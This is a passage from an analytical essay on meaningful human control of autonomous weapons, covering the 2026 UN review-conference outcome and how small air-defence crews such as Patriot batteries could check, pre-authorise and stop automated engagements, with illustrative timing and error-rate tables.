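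The chair told the group that whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. The December draft described a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A battery like Patriot, which has an automatic mode, would therefore seem to be covered even while its crew uses the semi-automatic mode, though the draft left room to exclude some types of system later.

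### Two more years

In resolution 80/57 of 1 December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly had already asked the convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". This request concerns procedure and sets no standard of human control. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention.

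The Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, citing Reuters). *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument remained open.

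The ICRC regretted the outcome. The month before, the General Assembly's First Committee had approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument, and the ICRC urged states to act on that call. A large majority in the committee cannot force a result under the convention, where one government's objection can block a decision. Until the parties agree on something binding, the September wording on control and human judgement creates no new obligation, and each government will apply its own reading of existing law.

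## What the team evidence implies for control over weapons

A government that wants its crews to control their weapons, whatever term it uses for that control, has to decide who sits at which screen, what each screen shows and what crew members say to each other before firing. Accounts of meaningful human control differ, but five demands recur. The table shows what each demand would require of a small crew at a shared display, and the basis for that inference.

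| Demand | What the crew needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the situation | Firing mode, state of the links and who is handling each track on the screen; intentions and outside news by voice | Experiments for showing who has taken a task; a case for the firing mode; theory for the rest |
| Doubt the machine | Somebody who consults more than the label, and whose objection has an effect | Experiments show that an extra person may not be enough; the remedy rests on theory and one case |
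| Have time | Seconds for a question and an answer, or limits that people chose beforehand | Arithmetic |
| Stop the attack | One unambiguous word, a working control and a rule for a lost link | Cases and theory |
| Answer for it | A named person for each decision, and a record of screens and speech | Cases |

### Understanding more than the symbols

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes three ways awareness fails: the person in control doesn't understand the weapon, trusts it too much, or knows too little about its surroundings. A shared display mainly helps with the third. The experiment with white icons supports using the display to show who has taken a task.

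Puscas (2022) writes in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that an interface should let people observe the system's status, predict its behaviour and influence it. The loss of the F-18 in 2003 shows how these three abilities depend on each other. The tactical director did not have the batteries' firing mode in mind, so he could not predict what a ready launcher would do, and his attempt to influence the system had the opposite effect. One remedy would be to show the mode on his screen, but no experiment described here has tested it.

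In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues asked eight soldiers to walk on a treadmill through a virtual town where dog-shaped robots helped search for explosion victims. The soldiers said they felt less in control when they didn't know what an out-of-sight robot was doing. In response, the researchers added a requirement to show each robot's location and activity.

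They propose to measure three things: a sense of control; whether the decision-maker had enough expertise, time and awareness; and whether people later judge that the team's behaviour matched their values. A crew could do well on the first and badly on the others. The team behind the Kabul drone strike may well have felt informed after watching the car for eight hours.

### Giving doubt something to work with

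Skitka's crews made as many errors as people working alone, so requiring two people to look at a label is a weak safeguard. A designer could start by showing the machine's uncertainty. Puscas describes interfaces that prompt the operator with "I need input" or "I do not know". Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, suggests that a pilot in combat may get more from the system's recommendation, reason, confidence and next action than from a full explanation. This proposal is untested and concerns a single pilot, but a missile crew is under similar time pressure.

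Some experiments support showing people what a machine is doing. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy*, the closing chapter of a book on military AI, cites a review of 17 experiments in which greater transparency had a promising effect on awareness and performance without adding workload. In Schraagen's own experiment on an automated car, people who saw what the system was doing in real time understood the situation better than those who received an explanation afterwards and those who received both. Adding explanations to a crowded screen could therefore do harm.

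Better understanding doesn't guarantee that anyone will reject a false label. Officers in the air-defence game behaved as if a missing sensor reading would have agreed with the readings they could see. A Patriot screen should therefore state that a sensor has given no reading instead of leaving a blank. This recommendation is an inference from the officers' mistakes, and the experiment didn't test it.

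A classifier's uncertainty estimates are of limited use because the classifier can be confidently wrong. The earlier calculation with two operators suggests giving one of them a source of information that does not depend on the classifier's label. In the example battery, the assistant might have the schedule of friendly flights and a track from a neighbouring radar, while the officer watches the fused picture. The assistant would then have to speak up, because the officer could no longer see everything the assistant knew. This arrangement fits the theory of distributed awareness, and the isolation of the battery that shot down the Tornado shows why it might matter.

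Another option is to give somebody the job of disagreeing, as the Air Force's inspector general proposed after the Kabul strike. Schraagen suggests that software could also criticise a commander's moral reasoning, by showing how acceptable an attack would be under different assumptions. But colleagues may discount a person who objects to everything, and software built on the same data as the classifier may miss the same things. A specific question such as "what friendly aircraft could look like this?" would probably work better than a general duty to be sceptical, because answering it requires somebody to look at new information.

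### How many questions fit?

Time determines how much of this a crew can use. If radar first sees a threat at distance r₁, the crew must decide by the time it reaches distance r₂, and it approaches at speed v, the time available is

t = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ v

Suppose a spoken check takes eight seconds, long enough for one person to ask a question and another to look and answer. All figures below are illustrative.

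| | Slower threat | Faster threat |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 300 m/s | 700 m/s |
| First seen at | 40 km | 25 km |
| Decision due by | 10 km | 10 km |
| Time available | 100 seconds | about 21 seconds |
| Complete spoken checks | 12 | 2 |
| Checks left if noticing the track and acting take 10 seconds | 11 | 1 |

With the slower threat, the officer can check whether the sensors agree, the assistant can look for a friendly flight, and the specialist can call battalion and wait for a reply. With the faster one, the crew may have time for only one of these checks. If four threats arrive together, the crew has time for three checks on each slower threat but only one check for every two faster threats.

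Patriot's automatic mode leaves even less time. Puscas says operators had 10 seconds to veto the computer's decision in 2003, while Cummings and colleagues give a figure of roughly 15 seconds. Either figure allows time for only one eight-second check.

A shared display could give the crew time for more checks in two ways. If another radar passed on the faster track at 32.4 km instead of 25 km, the crew would have 32 seconds, enough for four checks. If a clear screen cut each check to four seconds, the crew could complete five without seeing the threat any earlier. These gains assume that the other radar's track is correct and that people use the extra time to check it.

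### Deciding before the track appears

People have to make most of their decisions about the faster threat beforehand. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish control before a moral problem arises (prior control) from control as it arises (real-time control). Prior control leaves time to deliberate but relies on guesses about what will happen. Real-time control can draw on the latest information but may leave no time to think about it. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

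Their example is Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that defends ships and can fire automatically. Its users restrict that mode to open water and fast incoming missiles, where falling debris does less harm and targets are easier to identify. Schraagen adds that operators of such systems set minimum and maximum limits on features like a target's speed and angle of approach. The weapons will also destroy a friendly object that falls within those limits. The operators therefore rely on friendly aircraft to stay out of the way, as well as on the weapon to recognise a missile.

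A battery commander could give a similar order, for example allowing the crew to use automatic mode for 20 minutes, in one sector to the north, against tracks faster than 600 m/s, and only while no friendly flight is due there. The order covers the mode, the area, the duration and the rules for firing. The international rules that Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose have a comparable structure.

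Duration is the easiest of these to underestimate. If four friendly aircraft an hour cross the sector without appearing on the schedule, a mode that stays on for six hours will be active during about 24 crossings, compared with between one and two if it stays on for 20 minutes. The speed limit helps only if the radar measures speed correctly, and it does not protect against a false track that appears to be moving at 700 m/s.

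Under prior control, the crew may not be able to question each fast track, but they can keep checking whether the conditions behind the order still hold. For example, a friendly jet that another radar reports at 150 km, flying at 250 m/s, will take ten minutes to reach the battery. That gives the crew enough time to discuss the jet's route, call battalion and switch to semi-automatic mode, even though a missile arriving in the same sector would leave them only 21 seconds.

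Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes putting such decisions into an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents patients use to say what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. The commander would first watch the system in slowed-down simulations and work through its decisions one by one. Devitt argues that training can speed up some rule-of-thumb judgements, but not conscious deliberation.

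The medical precedent also gives reason for caution. Devitt reports extensive evidence that medical directives often have no link to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and earlier conversations rarely cover what actually happens. Devitt replies that an autonomous system can have fewer functions than a patient has possible illnesses, and won't later revise the agreement. That is a reasonable answer about the machine, but the circumstances around it can still change unexpectedly, as when a damaged friendly jet returns early by an unplanned route.

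The U.S. Army could go through an order like this in its existing back briefs. In a back brief, as Madison and colleagues describe it, subordinates explain in detail how they will carry out a mission, what could go wrong and how they will coordinate with neighbouring units. A commander could ask, "What happens if I order a launcher to ready while you're in automatic mode?" The answer would take longer than 21 seconds, but there is time for it the evening before the mission.

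#### Is control beforehand enough?

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier human input cannot substitute for control while a weapon is in use, and that forces may need to run autonomous systems at human speed. This is persuasive for an attack that a commander can postpone. If a drone has found a suspected militant and people need five minutes to check the target, the drone can often wait, and losing the target is usually better than killing the wrong person. But a ship's crew can't slow down an incoming missile. The case for relying mainly on earlier human input is therefore much stronger for intercepting missiles than for attacking people.

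Schraagen places more trust in control exercised before activation. In the chapter's terms, people decide what a weapon is for and what limits it must respect (mission autonomy), and the weapon selects and engages targets within those limits (platform autonomy). Eggert, a contributor to the same book, objects that control before activation doesn't show that control afterwards is unnecessary. If a person programs a weapon to attack enemy fighters, the weapon still chooses which individuals to attack. Schraagen replies that a weapon whose choices fall outside human control has not been properly tested, and that commanders would refuse to use it.

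The Patriot record makes that reply less convincing, because the Army sent the system to Iraq despite its known problems identifying friendly aircraft. Testing gives people control only if someone has the authority and the willingness to act on bad results. Schraagen also acknowledges that test conditions may not match the conditions in which a commander uses a system.

One of the patterns van Diggelen and colleagues propose combines both forms of control. People make the moral choices in advance and can still intervene until the last moment. For the faster threat, that last intervention may consist only of one person saying "hold".

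### Who can say "hold"?

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* says that to intervene, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a communication link or physical control. It warns that supervision is not a complete solution, partly because of automation bias and the "moral buffer", in which operators who act through a screen may feel distant from the consequences.

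A crew also has to agree on who may intervene. One workable rule is that only the officer can authorise a shot but anyone can stop it, although this also stops more shots at real missiles, as the earlier calculation showed. If the crew has 100 seconds, a hold could pause the engagement for one more check before the officer decides, but if it has only 21 seconds, that pause would take more than a third of the time.

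A crew can reduce the risk of another ambiguous order by reserving one word for stopping and practising it in each firing mode. Midwood proposes making advisory, consent-based and pre-authorised modes visibly distinct. A battery could display a coloured border on every console and at battalion headquarters whenever the system can fire without a person's approval.

Before any track appears, the crew also needs a rule for what to do if the voice link fails, because an order to hold may not arrive. Returning to semi-automatic mode protects friendly aircraft, but an enemy could then slow the battery's response by jamming the link. A commander might accept that risk far from the front but not during a missile attack.

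### Knowing who decided what

Midwood recommends a traceable chain from input to recommendation, authorisation, execution and outcome. For a crew, the record should also include what people said between the recommendation and the authorisation, what each screen showed and who had set the firing rules. The Vincennes inquiry had to rely largely on testimony to establish what the crew had said to each other.

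Recording alone is unlikely to make people more vigilant, since making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. It might even discourage junior crew members from voicing doubts that could later look foolish. Its clearest benefit is that an inquiry could determine whether a label or an order was wrong, or find that someone had raised the right objection and received no answer.

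Even when a record names the person who made each decision, the wrong person can be blamed. Devitt holds that moral responsibility requires freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act. An operator who had ten seconds to respond and saw a false label marked as high confidence may have had little knowledge of the circumstances and little ability to act. Van Diggelen and colleagues apply Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone to this situation, in which a person takes the blame for faults in a system that never gave them a real chance to intervene. The officer who approved automatic mode for six hours may bear more responsibility than the operator who failed to veto one shot.

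### Objections to relying on a crew

Adding people to a team may leave nobody responsible, which van Diggelen and colleagues call the problem of many hands. Schraagen argues that distributing decisions doesn't blur accountability, because investigators can look at the organisation instead of the last operator. This works only if the organisation's members have separate, identifiable duties. The Vincennes had a clear chain of command, yet nobody in the Navy was disciplined. A crew could assign one person to check the flight schedule, one to watch the firing mode and one to authorise the shot, so that each omission can be traced to someone. Cutting the crew to one person would make it easier to assign blame, but would not make that person better informed.

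Skitka's result is harder to answer because it counts against any defence ministry that cites two operators at one display as proof of human control. A separate source or a dedicated checker could plausibly do better, but no experiment described here has tested this. Until one does, a ministry has reason to treat these arrangements as promising trials rather than established safeguards.

Armed forces also want smaller crews and faster decisions. Several soldiers in van Diggelen and colleagues' virtual town valued control but did not want it to increase their workload, for example by requiring them to approve many of a robot's actions. The researchers concluded that designers should limit communication and rely more on prior control. Batteries could also save staff by sharing a checker. One person at battalion headquarters with an independent source could serve four batteries, making three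 checks for each in the 100-second case. In the 21-second case, that person could check two tracks at most. In either case, a failed link would leave every battery without a checker.

A reliable machine creates a different problem, because the people supervising it have less to contribute. Puscas describes Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum", in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information or take over successfully as automation becomes better and more dependable. Their objections are also more likely to be wrong. Suppose a checker with an independent source catches 80 per cent of false hostile labels and wrongly objects to 5 per cent of correct ones.

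| For every 1,000 hostile labels | 100 are false | 10 are false |
|---|---|---|
| Correct objections | 80 | 8 |
| Mistaken objections | 45 | about 50 |
| Share of objections that are correct | 64% | 14% |

With the better machine, the checker makes about six mistaken objections for each friendly aircraft it saves. That is worthwhile if a mistaken objection takes eight seconds out of 100, but it may not be if the delay lets through a missile, which could kill more people than were aboard the aircraft. In the fastest engagements, a crew that sets careful limits and then stays quiet may well do better than one that keeps interrupting.

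Schraagen discusses Mary Cummings's suggestion that weapons for moving and emerging targets should require certification instead of direct human control. Rigorous tests would have to show that the weapons perform better than people would in similar circumstances. For a crewed battery, a more useful comparison is between the machine alone and the same machine with a crew that can object. If the crew adds nothing in the last 20 seconds, its members should concentrate on the limits and on changes in air traffic.

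The comparison also has to use realistic traffic, because when threats are rare, even a low error rate can make many of the alarms false. In 2003 there were about 41,000 coalition flights and nine missile engagements. If each flight had passed one battery once, a classifier that labelled one friendly flight in 10,000 as hostile would have produced about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its hostile labels would have been wrong.
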